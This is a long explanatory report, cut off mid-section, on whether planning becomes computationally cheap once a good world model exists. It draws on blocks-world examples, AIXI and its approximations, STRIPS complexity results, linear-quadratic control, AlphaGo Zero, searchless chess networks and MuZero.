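# Is planning cheap once a good world model exists?

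## What the claim says and what planning can cost

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting what they would lead to. A system that plans has a way to make these predictions, which researchers now usually call a world model, and a procedure that uses them to choose an action. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the difficulty lies in each. Some hold that prediction is the hard part of intelligence, so a system that predicts the world well needs only a simple search to act well. Others point to systems that predict well but plan badly.

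Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943, Craik suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and act more safely as a result. In this description, the ability to test alternatives and choose the best seems to come with the model. The idea has gone in and out of fashion since, and several prominent researchers now favor it, including Yann LeCun. His proposed architecture has a world model as one of its six modules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*.

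In this report, a world model is anything that predicts what follows from a given state and action, whether a person wrote it or a network learned it. Gu (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, defines it similarly in the lecture *World of World Modeling*, as the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to earn reward. Gu also quotes a complaint by the computer scientist Jitendra Malik that control theorists had a perfectly good name, "dynamics model", from 1960 on, and that the newer term has left people unsure which definition they are discussing.

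The strongest form of the claim is that, given a world model accurate enough for the task, a short, general search program will find good actions for almost any goal, with no knowledge of the task beyond what the model contains. The claim is attractive because a world model predicts what each action will do, so a loop that checks every available option and keeps the one with the best predicted result seems to be enough. If the goal changes, the same loop still works, because only the meaning of "best" has changed.

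### Three blocks on a table

In a toy planning task, three blocks, a, b and c, lie side by side on a table, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c.

A state specifies what each block rests on. There are thirteen states: one with all three blocks on the table, six with one block on another and the third alone, and six with all three in a tower. A move takes a block with nothing on top and puts it on the table or on another block with nothing on top. The world model is the rule that gives the next state for each state and move, s′ = f(s, m). For this task, the rule takes a few lines of code and is exactly right.

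The objective is the score the planner tries to raise, here 1 for the finished tower and 0 for everything else. The planner is the procedure that uses f to choose moves, and the horizon is the number of moves ahead it considers.

A person can quickly work out the plan by hand. Block a ends up on top, so it must move last, after b is on c. The plan is therefore "b onto c, then a onto b". A search can find the same plan without this reasoning by trying every sequence of moves. There are six possible first moves, and each leaves three possible second moves, so searching to a horizon of two takes 6 + 18 = 24 queries to the model. Exactly one of the 18 two-move sequences builds the tower. With a horizon of one, the same search is useless because no single move scores above 0.

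Policies and value functions can both reduce the amount of search needed. A policy maps a state directly to a move, for example "if everything is on the table, put b on c". A value function estimates the future reward from a state. In this task, we can use the number of moves still needed, where fewer is better. The table below shows that number after each possible first move, next to a cruder guide, the number of the two wanted pairs (a on b, b on c) still missing.

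| First move | Wanted pairs still missing | Moves really needed |
|---|---|---|
| b onto c | 1 | 1 |
| a onto b | 1 | 3 |
| b onto a | 2 | 2 |
| a onto c | 2 | 3 |
| c onto a | 2 | 3 |
| c onto b | 2 | 3 |

A planner that uses the right-hand column needs to look only one move ahead. The crude count gives "b onto c" and "a onto b" the same score, although "a onto b" buries b and has to be undone, so a planner that relies on it must search further to find this out. Such aids are called search guidance, whether a person wrote them or a network learned them, and better guidance leaves less searching to do.

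### Four things that "cheap" can mean

People who call planning cheap, or expensive, often have different expenses in mind, and much of the disagreement becomes clearer once these are apart.

One is the labor of writing the planning program, which is usually small. The block search is a dozen lines, and even planners for robots can be short. A common method, the cross-entropy method, samples a batch of random action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, keeps the best few, samples new sequences resembling those, and repeats. If "planning is cheap" means only that such programs are short, there is little to dispute.

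Planning also takes computation at the moment of decision, and the amount can grow very large even when the model stays simple. With k options at each step and a horizon of H steps, an exhaustive search examines kᴴ sequences, so ten options and twenty steps give 10²⁰. The number of states grows too. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements and ten blocks have 58,941,091, although the rule for moving a block is the same length in both cases.

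Theorists have studied how many queries a planner must make to a perfect simulator. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, recall a 2002 result by Kearns and colleagues. A planner that needs a good action for only one state can find it with a number of queries that does not depend on the number of states, but without further structure in the task, that number is exponential in the horizon, H. Weisz and colleagues added such structure. Their planner receives d numbers describing each state and action, and is guaranteed that the true value of every action is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the same unknown weights throughout. They proved that in the worst case any sound planner still needs a number of queries exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller. Their construction hides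 one good action among a great many whose descriptions look almost unrelated, and makes the difference in reward at the final step exponentially small.

This worst-case result depends on random rewards at the last step. For tasks with no randomness, earlier work had found a planner that picks a poor action at most d times, however often it plays. The theorem shows that a perfect simulator does not by itself guarantee that good actions can be found with little computation; that conclusion needs some further fact about the task. Because it covers only the worst case, the theorem does not show that planning takes a lot of computation for tasks such as cooking or driving.

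Planning can also require a third kind of computation, which is learning the guidance that makes a search feasible. In the block task, the right-hand column of the table replaces the search with a quick lookup, but someone has to compute that column first, and for a game like Go nobody can write it down. A network can learn an approximation from a large number of practice games. A planner with such a network may need little computation during play because most of the work was done in training. Whether the original claim looks true depends a lot on whether that work counts as part of planning or part of the model. A value function depends on the objective as well as on the world, so it seems wrong to count it as part of the world model.

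Finally, planning needs an objective and a model that are reliable at the extremes, not just on average, because a search picks the best-scoring option out of thousands of candidates. In the block task, for example, an objective that scored only the height of block a would give a perfect score to the wrong tower, with a on c on b. With learned models, the errors are harder to foresee. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that these models typically train on recorded expert behavior, while the planner can propose action sequences that no expert would produce. The model's predictions go wrong on those unfamiliar sequences, and even small errors add up as the planner rolls the model forward. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that an optimizer concentrates on the sequences where the model's mistakes happen to make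 the outcome look good, so a low predicted error is weak evidence of success.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect. They ran standard planners on published world models that predict in the internal features of an image encoder, and executed the current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. In one task, Wall, an agent must go through a door to reach another room. The planner was the cross-entropy method, which usually runs 30 rounds with 300 candidates each, or 9,000 imagined futures for a single plan. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the plan's predicted cost kept falling. After the usual 30 rounds, the planner's current plan failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved.

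More computation at decision time made the results worse, and the model's own predictions gave almost no warning of this before the plans were tried. When Tian and colleagues used predicted cost to tell failing plans from working ones, they scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Still, the damage was uneven. Seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, while the other six lost at most 8%. Errors in the Wall training data, where recorded positions disagreed with the images, caused part of the problem on that task. The repair adds a small network that infers the actions back from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions do not match. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in any of the tests. A model fine-tuned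 on corrected data reached 82%. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that these are defects of the model, and that the claim was always about good models. But a good model would then have to do much more than predict accurately on familiar data.

A planner can do well on one of these counts and poorly on another. The cross-entropy planner on Wall is easy to write and needs no learned guidance, but it makes thousands of predictions per plan, and the model's errors make its plans worse. A Go program with a well-trained network may play a decent move with hardly any search, but only after an enormous amount of training.

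### Planning on the spot and planning beforehand

How the computation is divided depends on when the planning takes place. Decision-time planning starts when the system reaches a new state, ends when it chooses an action, and starts again at the next state. The 24 queries in the block task are an example. Background planning uses the model ahead of time to generate simulated experience, which gradually improves a policy or value function. When the system has to act, it only needs to look up or compute the policy's action.

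For the blocks, background planning could mean running the model from every state and recording the best move in a lookup table. The table has twelve entries, since the finished tower needs none, and no search is necessary once it is built. But it works for only one goal. If the goal changes to c on b on a, four of the twelve entries no longer hold (when no blocks are stacked, for instance, b must now go onto a), and the old goal tower needs its own entry. The decision-time planner needs only the new objective.

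Real background-planning systems work on the same principle but use neural networks instead of tables. *M3* (2025) has a world model with separate modules for different kinds of input, and it trains its policy entirely on simulated experience. *PWM* first trains a world model on recorded data from many tasks, then extracts policies from it. *PWM* reports that a suitably smoothed model can be easier to optimize against than the real dynamics, which modestly supports the view that planning becomes easy once the model exists.

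*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), a blog essay, uses this trade-off to question the idea of a freestanding planner. It grants that the world model, planner and reward could in principle be separate parts, each replaceable without changing the others. However, full planning at every step is "extremely computationally prohibitive", so engineers train a network to absorb the results of planning, which later chapters call amortized planning. This makes the system less flexible, because a policy trained for one reward may be very bad for another. The essay places full separation at one end of a scale and practical systems, including brains, somewhere along it. It offers no measurements, and how steep the trade-off is remains an open question.

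### Ruthenis's argument and its doubters

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis states the optimistic view plainly. Ruthenis imagines that interpretability researchers, who try to read what trained networks have learned, can read and edit everything in an advanced system's world model but can't read its goals and plans. They could then keep the world model and discard the rest of the system. With some more insight into how agency works, they might write a general-purpose search by hand and run it over the model. Ruthenis sees such a search as little more than an orderly way to use what the model already contains, and calls it "probably fairly simple".

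Ruthenis argues that a planner needs access to all the facts in its world model, because nobody can tell in advance which ones a goal will make relevant. This creates pressure for the model to keep its concepts in one consistent format, and a search that can handle that format can handle any concept in the model. Ruthenis admits that the evidence from current networks is mixed. When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but it did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome.

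Read literally, the argument is about the labor of writing the program, and it is most plausible there. Ruthenis says little about how long the search would run and leaves its objective open, with human values and corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction) among the candidates. Ruthenis also concedes that advanced world-modeling may be impossible without general-purpose search, in which case nobody could build the model first and add the planner afterwards. In a later post, *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis expects the work to lie in the world model and plans to spend years building an "inert" one with no agent on top. This hope is related to the older dispute over "tool AI", systems meant to inform people without acting for them.

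John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had offered an answer to the worry about running time in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). Wentworth argues that people planning a trip to the shops start from the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, find a free slot, and only then choose a shop. Critics, Wentworth objects, instead picture search as generating whole plans at random and throwing out the bad ones, which is hopeless for large problems. The general method people use is relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easy problem that remains, and using its solution to guide the search on the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a rough but useful guide. A short program could in this way produce its own guidance for each new problem. Wentworth adds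 that guidance tends to depend on the environment more than on the goal, so much of it carries over when the goal changes.

This is the best case for the view that planning takes little computation. In the block task, ignoring the rule that a block must be clear before it moves gives the crude count in the table. That count removes four of the six first moves from immediate consideration without any training, but it doesn't distinguish the right move from one that has to be undone. Leon Lang, in a comment on Wentworth's post, objects that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction unless one already has some sense of how the problem divides up. Wentworth claims only that the method covers a broad range of realistic problems, since solving every problem would be computationally intractable, and only cases can show how broad that range is.

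Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who tests language models on planning tasks, doubts that their fluent knowledge about actions amounts to an ability to plan. Good prediction also may not imply a world model that a search could use. Quanta Magazine describes a network that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, although it had learned no coherent map of the streets, and its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random.

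## When the model is exact: AIXI, Blocksworld, chess and Go

In the Wall task, errors in the learned model made it hard to tell how hard planning itself was. Board games and block puzzles don't have this problem, because their rules are a complete and exact world model that fits on a page or two. Any remaining difficulty must lie in choosing the actions. A more extreme case is AIXI, an idealized theoretical agent whose predictor is about as good as any that has to learn from experience could be.

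### AIXI's equation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of ideal behavior for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its objective is the total reward over the next m steps. Number those steps 1 to m, and write a for actions, x for percepts and r for rewards. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give an equation for the agent's choice that comes to this in slightly simpler notation:

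```
plan:     a₁* = argmax_a₁ Σ_x₁ max_a₂ Σ_x₂ … max_aₘ Σ_xₘ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · W
predict:  W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that fits
```

W is the weight of one possible future. It is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then outputs the percepts x₁ to xₘ when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ. Here ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. In effect, the agent considers every computable explanation of its past and gives shorter ones more weight.

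The rest of the equation is planning, and is easiest to read from right to left. The agent adds up the rewards in each possible future. At the last step, it averages these totals over the possible percepts, weighted by W, and keeps the action with the best average. It then repeats this one step earlier at a time until it has chosen the first action. Researchers call this expectimax because it alternates expectations with maxima. It can be programmed as a function of about five lines that calls itself. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012 review, discusses how a single line could capture the essence of intelligence, and argues that there is no reason to assume in advance that ideal behavior lacks a simple description.

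The predictor's expected squared errors over the agent's whole life add up to at most K · ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693, even if the agent lives forever, so the errors must eventually become tiny. But nobody can compute W, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever produce a given output, and no algorithm can decide this in general.

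AIXI's prediction is impossible and its planning is finite, but the planning can still take too long to be practical even if someone supplies W. With 4 actions, 4 possible percepts and a horizon of 10 steps, expectimax would have to visit 16¹⁰ branches, or about 1.1 trillion, and better prediction would not reduce that number. At a billion branches per second, choosing a single action would take 18 minutes. Doubling the horizon to 20 steps would raise the time to 38 million years, though the program would still be only five lines long.

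### Sampling the tree

Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. For prediction, they replaced the sum over all programs with a sum over a much smaller family of models, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures and runs more trials on the branches that look promising.

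Each trial starts at the present and works down the tree. At every node, the search picks the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + C · √(log T / Tₐ),

where T is the number of trials that have passed through the node, Tₐ is the number that tried action a there, and the averages are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second term grows for neglected actions, so the search returns to them now and then, and the constant C sets how often. After each action, the model supplies one random percept, which spares the search from listing every percept that could occur. When the trial reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one node, plays random actions up to the horizon, and uses the total reward to update the averages along its path.

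The reduction in computation can be very large. In one test, the agent moves blindly around a 4 × 4 grid and earns a reward of 1 in the bottom right corner. With 4 actions, 2 possible percepts and a horizon of 12, the full tree has 8¹², or about 69 billion, branches. The agent played almost perfectly with 500 trials per move, which required at most 6,000 predictions and took 0.3 seconds. But the number of trials needed varied widely between tasks of similar size. A one-dimensional maze needed 250. Tiger, in which the agent must listen before it opens one of two doors, needed 25,000 trials and 10.6 seconds per move, although the horizon was only 5.

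Given unlimited trials, this search converges on the expectimax answer, but convergence guarantees little when the number of trials is fixed. Veness and colleagues also tried a simpler planner that builds no tree. It tries each possible first action many times, follows it with random actions, and picks the action with the best average. This is enough for the three blocks on the table, because one of the three possible second moves after "b onto c" completes the tower, and none does after any other first move. The simple planner also matched the tree search or came close on seven of the eight tasks tested. Veness and colleagues suggest that in such modest tasks an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

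The eighth task was an extended version of Tiger in which the agent starts out seated, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. Tree search earned 3.97 per step and the simple planner −0.97, although both used the same learned model and the same number of trials. The likely reason is that random actions after standing up open doors blindly, for an average loss of 35 (a gain of 30 for the gold, a loss of 100 for the tiger). Standing up therefore looks like a mistake to the simple planner even when the agent knows where the tiger is, so the agent stays seated and listens, losing 1 each time.

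The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Veness and colleagues point out that planning in this game would be hard even with the true rules. Their agent learned to find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with more experience and with more search. Its main remaining weakness was that it had not yet learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

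### Predicting one's own actions

Another drawback of searching at every step is that the agent has to plan again whenever a new percept arrives, and it loses most of its earlier work. The program of Veness and colleagues can keep only the part of the search tree below what actually happened. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent, Self-AIXI, that stores the work instead. Self-AIXI has AIXI's model of the environment and a model of itself, which is a weighted mixture of policies that it updates by watching its own actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would receive if it took that action now and then behaved as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

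The change removes all the maxima from the equation except the first. The value of each action is then an average over possible futures, which is easy to estimate from a sample. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 sampled futures per action give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many futures are possible. In the example with 4 actions and 10 steps, that means 400,000 predictions instead of 1.1 trillion branches, provided that a computer can run both models.

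A single such choice improves on the agent's current habits by only one step. But the agent then observes its improved choice, its self-model begins to predict similar choices later, and its next estimates are based on better behavior. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain conditions Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. In small experiments with computable approximations, the self-predicting agent outperformed the searching one in three environments and matched it in two.

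The conditions have since drawn criticism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that the result depends on the agent's real policy being among those its self-model considers, which is awkward because the policy itself depends on the self-model. A second, technical condition concerns actions the agent does not usually take, and Catt and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that it holds. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed this second condition by having the agent act at random on a small fraction of steps. If that fraction is small enough, their agent comes within any chosen margin of optimal behavior. The first condition remains, and theorists can meet it only with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

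Kim and Lee went further and dropped the world model. For each candidate action, their agent, AIQI, uses its history to predict the total reward that will follow, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It never simulates the environment, but it too comes within any chosen margin of optimal behavior in the long run. So neither a planner nor an explicit world model is necessary for good behavior, at least for an agent with unlimited experience and an ideal learner.

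However, if AIQI learns from a record of another agent's behavior, it may choose the actions that would be best if it went on behaving like that agent. AIXI can learn to act optimally from such a record whenever any agent can, because it models the environment rather than the rewards that one way of behaving has brought. None of these theorems establishes how long the learning takes, so although they show that prediction can replace search, they can't show that this saves computation.

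*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI may also describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. For example, someone deciding whether to take a job abroad assumes they will handle the move roughly as they have handled earlier ones, without working out every later choice.

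### What complexity theory proves

AIXI's tree is large partly because anything computable might happen next. Complexity theorists study planning tasks without that uncertainty. The classic notation for these tasks is STRIPS, from 1971, an ancestor of the PDDL language that planning programs use today. A STRIPS task has a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "b is on c", a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The list of actions is an exact world model, and it is usually short.

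*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the task. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists for them. *Complexity Results for Planning* (Bylander, 1991) had already shown that the result holds even when every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

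Part of the reason is that a short description can require a very long plan. Suppose a row of 20 switches, all off, must all end up on. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its left is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. The switches therefore count in binary, and the shortest plan has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 steps, even though the world model has only 20 rules. Only one move is possible at each step in this example, but in other STRIPS tasks a planner faces both very long plans and many options at each step.

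Blocksworld, the general version of the block task, is far easier than that if any valid plan will do. A planner can put every block on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. With ten blocks, this takes at most 18 moves, which can be worked out in almost no time.

Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems, many in scheduling and routing, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose block a sits on b and block c sits on d, and the goal is to have a on d and c on b. Blocks a and c each sit where the other has to go, so one of them must first move to the table, and the shortest plan has three moves instead of two.

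Moving either block to the table breaks a single deadlock. In a large task, many deadlocks overlap, and moving one well-chosen block may break several at once. The hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all. Gupta and Nau report that without deadlocks, a simple hill-climbing method finds the shortest plan. In a related paper, *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, Gupta and Nau (1991) observe that the right algorithm easily handles the domain's famous traps, in which achieving one goal undoes another. The difficulty is deciding which of several useful actions helps the most goals.

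If the recipe leaves alone every block that already stands correctly on a correct stack, its plan is also at most twice as long as the shortest one, because it moves each of the other blocks at most twice and any plan has to move each of them at least once. That is probably good enough for someone tidying a table, but it may not be for a crane operator who pays for every lift.

Tasks with random outcomes need another kind of search. The expectimax tree has a branch for every outcome, so it is too large to search if an action could lead to any of a million states. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes an algorithm that tries each action a fixed number of times in a simulator. It does the same from each state it reaches, down to the horizon, then works back up the tree as expectimax does, averaging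 over outcomes and taking the maximum over actions. This works because, as in an opinion poll, the sample needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the population.

With 4 actions, 10 samples of each and a horizon of 10, the sampled tree has 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, branches. If each action has a million possible outcomes, the full tree has about 10⁶⁶ branches, so the sample covers about one in 10⁵⁰. But 10¹⁶ is thousands of times more than the 1.1 trillion branches in the AIXI example, where a full search had only four percepts to consider after each action. The sampled tree still grows exponentially with the horizon, and Weisz and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that planners cannot avoid this growth in the worst case.

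### A long horizon with a cheap solution

Planning can take little computation even over a long horizon. Control engineers have known since about 1960 how to solve a large family of tasks exactly and with little computation. In these tasks, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the penalty for error is quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples the penalty. Keeping an aircraft level or a motor at constant speed is often close enough to this description.

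In the simplest case, the state s is a single number that should stay near zero. An action a changes it to s + a, and each step costs s² + a². The planner starts from the end. After the last action only the final error remains, and it costs s². With one action left, the planner minimizes s² + a² + (s + a)². Setting the derivative to zero gives a = −0.5s, and the minimum is 1.5s². That is again a number times s², so the same calculation works for the step before. If the cost of everything still to come is p·s², then the best action is

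a = −(p / (1 + p)) · s,

and the cost including the current step is (1 + p / (1 + p)) · s². Starting with p = 1, the best response to an error of s is −0.5s with one action left, −0.6s with two, −0.615s with three, and it settles at about −0.618s.

Each extra step of horizon adds one line of arithmetic, even though the agent has infinitely many possible actions at every step. With many state variables, p becomes a matrix and the line becomes a few matrix multiplications, so the computation grows in proportion to the horizon and roughly with the cube of the number of variables. Random disturbances to the state don't change the best action as long as they average to zero and don't depend on the state or the action.

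The method works because the value function keeps the same short formula however far ahead the planner looks. Nobody knows of such a formula for a Go position or a blocks task. Even a small change to the problem can remove this property. If a wall stands between the agent and its target, so that the agent must go round one side or the other, the value function is no longer quadratic, even though the model is still short and exact.

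### What the worst case says about ordinary tasks

These results do rule out one reading of the claim that planning takes little compute once a good world model exists. Unless nearly all complexity theorists are wrong, no short, general program plans quickly for every task that has an exact model. Bylander's planner already has a perfect model, so better prediction can't help it.

Worst-case hardness results are a poor guide to how much computation it takes to plan a dinner or a delivery round. They show that any fast method must fail on some tasks, but those may be tasks that nobody ever meets. They also describe how computation grows with the size of the problem, and a problem that becomes hopeless with a thousand blocks may take a fraction of a second with ten. Everyday goals tend to interfere with each other only a little, and people rarely insist on the shortest plan. Part of Bylander's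 1994 paper catalogs restrictions that make planning tractable, and an optimist can reasonably hope that the world satisfies something like them much of the time.

But such structure saves work only once a planner uses it. The random rollouts of Veness and colleagues and the linear controller both rely on facts already implicit in the model. The controller expresses those facts as a formula, while the rollouts fail to reveal the value of standing up in Extended Tiger. Wentworth hopes that one general method, relaxation, can find most of the useful structure by itself. For Go, the method that worked was training on millions of games.

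### Go with and without search

Go has had exact rules for more than two thousand years, and a competent programmer can code them in an afternoon. Even so, no program beat a top professional in an even match until DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. Earlier programs lacked the guidance to search well. An empty board allows 361 first moves and 129,960 two-move sequences, so a search with 1,600 trials cannot try every two-move sequence even once.

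*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned such guidance without copying human games. A single network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move, which serves as a policy, and an estimate v of who will win, which serves as a value function. The tree search resembles the one in the AIXI approximation, with two changes. AlphaGo Zero multiplies the bonus for rarely tried moves by p, so moves with a low p get few trials. It also stops and uses v where the earlier program played random actions to the horizon.

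The search in turn trains the network. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself and searches before each move, and the search produces improved move probabilities π, based on how many trials each move received. The final result of the game is z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls v toward the real result, and the second pulls p toward the choices that the search made. The better network then guides a better search, which produces better targets. This is an example of amortized planning. Self-AIXI's self-model does a similar job, and Catt and colleagues present their theory partly as an explanation of why systems like this one work.

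After the program had trained for 40 days on 29 million games, Silver and colleagues compared it with its network alone, which played the move with the highest p. They rated both on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
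| AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 2,130 points. By the usual Elo formula, taken literally, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. So even after 29 million games of practice, a few seconds of search still greatly improved its play. But training had also made the network, without any search, nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which beat a champion by searching with the help of 176 graphics processors.

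That training was itself mostly search. In a shorter run of three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games with 1,600 trials per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is about 1.6 trillion trials, more than all the branches of the ten-step AIXI tree. Better prediction of the board would not have reduced this work, because the model was perfect from the start.

Predicting expert moves was no substitute for search either. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on records of human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within a day. AlphaGo Zero was itself weak at ladders, long forced chases across the board that human beginners learn early and that it learned only late in training. A ladder's outcome is presumably hard to judge at a glance, though it is simple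 to work out move by move.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without searching during play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

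The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It had not memorized its positions, since almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. Ruoss and colleagues also tested programs in a tournament against each other and on 10,000 chess puzzles, which count as solved only if the whole sequence of moves is right.

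| Program | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 trials | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 trials | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
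| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s for the whole position | 2935 | 100% |

AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, gained 693 points from 400 trials of search, and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero gained 566. The new network almost matched AlphaZero with search on puzzles but finished 171 points behind it in the tournament, and 412 behind the version of Stockfish used to train it. The two Stockfish rows use about the same total time per position, since a position has roughly 30 legal moves. Stockfish scored 224 points higher when a single search divided the time among the moves than when each move got an equal share.

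The network did far worse against other programs than against people, with a Lichess rating of only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons, among them that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and that people resign lost positions. Resignations matter because the network had trouble finishing games from winning positions. When several moves all lead to near-certain victory, they get almost the same score, and the network keeps no information from one move to the next. It may start on one way of forcing checkmate, switch to another, and eventually fail to win. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check such positions and choose among the winning moves, so their "searchless" player did use some search.

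Whether larger networks would close the remaining gap is unclear. In tests with the number of parameters held fixed, networks with more layers generally solved more puzzles, but the benefit stopped at about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues note that layers could in principle carry out the steps of a search one after another, which would make the distinction between searching and not searching less sharp. They also report that the Leela team's later networks, which had an architecture adapted to chess, played better than their own networks of the same size and needed less computation.

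The network still depended on search for its training data. Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, or about 24 years, to produce the 15.3 billion scores. In the same time, it could have chosen its own moves in all 530 million positions of the training set, so the network would have to play roughly that many moves to save as much computation as the labeling used. That estimate leaves out the computation for training and running the network, and Ruoss and colleagues call the network too slow for computer tournaments. Amortized planning makes more sense for a system that faces the same kind of decision billions of times, or one that has to react faster than any search could finish.

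Like the lookup table for the blocks, the stored work serves only one objective. Suppose a player wanted to keep both queens on the board for as long as possible and did not care who won. The rules of chess would still predict every position exactly, but the network's scores and Stockfish's own evaluations would be nearly useless. A plain search could start on the new goal at once, but without guidance it would reach only a few moves ahead. Anything stronger would need another round of searching and training.

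## MuZero: tree search in a learned model

AlphaGo Zero searched with the true rules of Go. For most tasks nobody can write such rules down, so a system has to learn its world model from experience and plan with whatever errors the model contains. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that does this. MuZero trained on Go, chess, the Japanese board game shogi and 57 Atari 2600 video games without being given their rules. It matched AlphaZero, which had the rules, on the board games and set a new record on the Atari games.

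MuZero's search is almost the same as AlphaZero's, with a learned model in place of the rules. This suggests that a planner is easy to add, but the evidence is limited because MuZero also learned its search guidance together with the model. Other researchers have since tested how much each part of the system contributes.

### One simulation, step by step

MuZero has three neural networks. The encoder h turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. In Atari games, it receives the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy p and a value v, as AlphaGo Zero's network did for a board position.

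```
encode:    s⁰ = h(recent observations)
imagine:   r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹)
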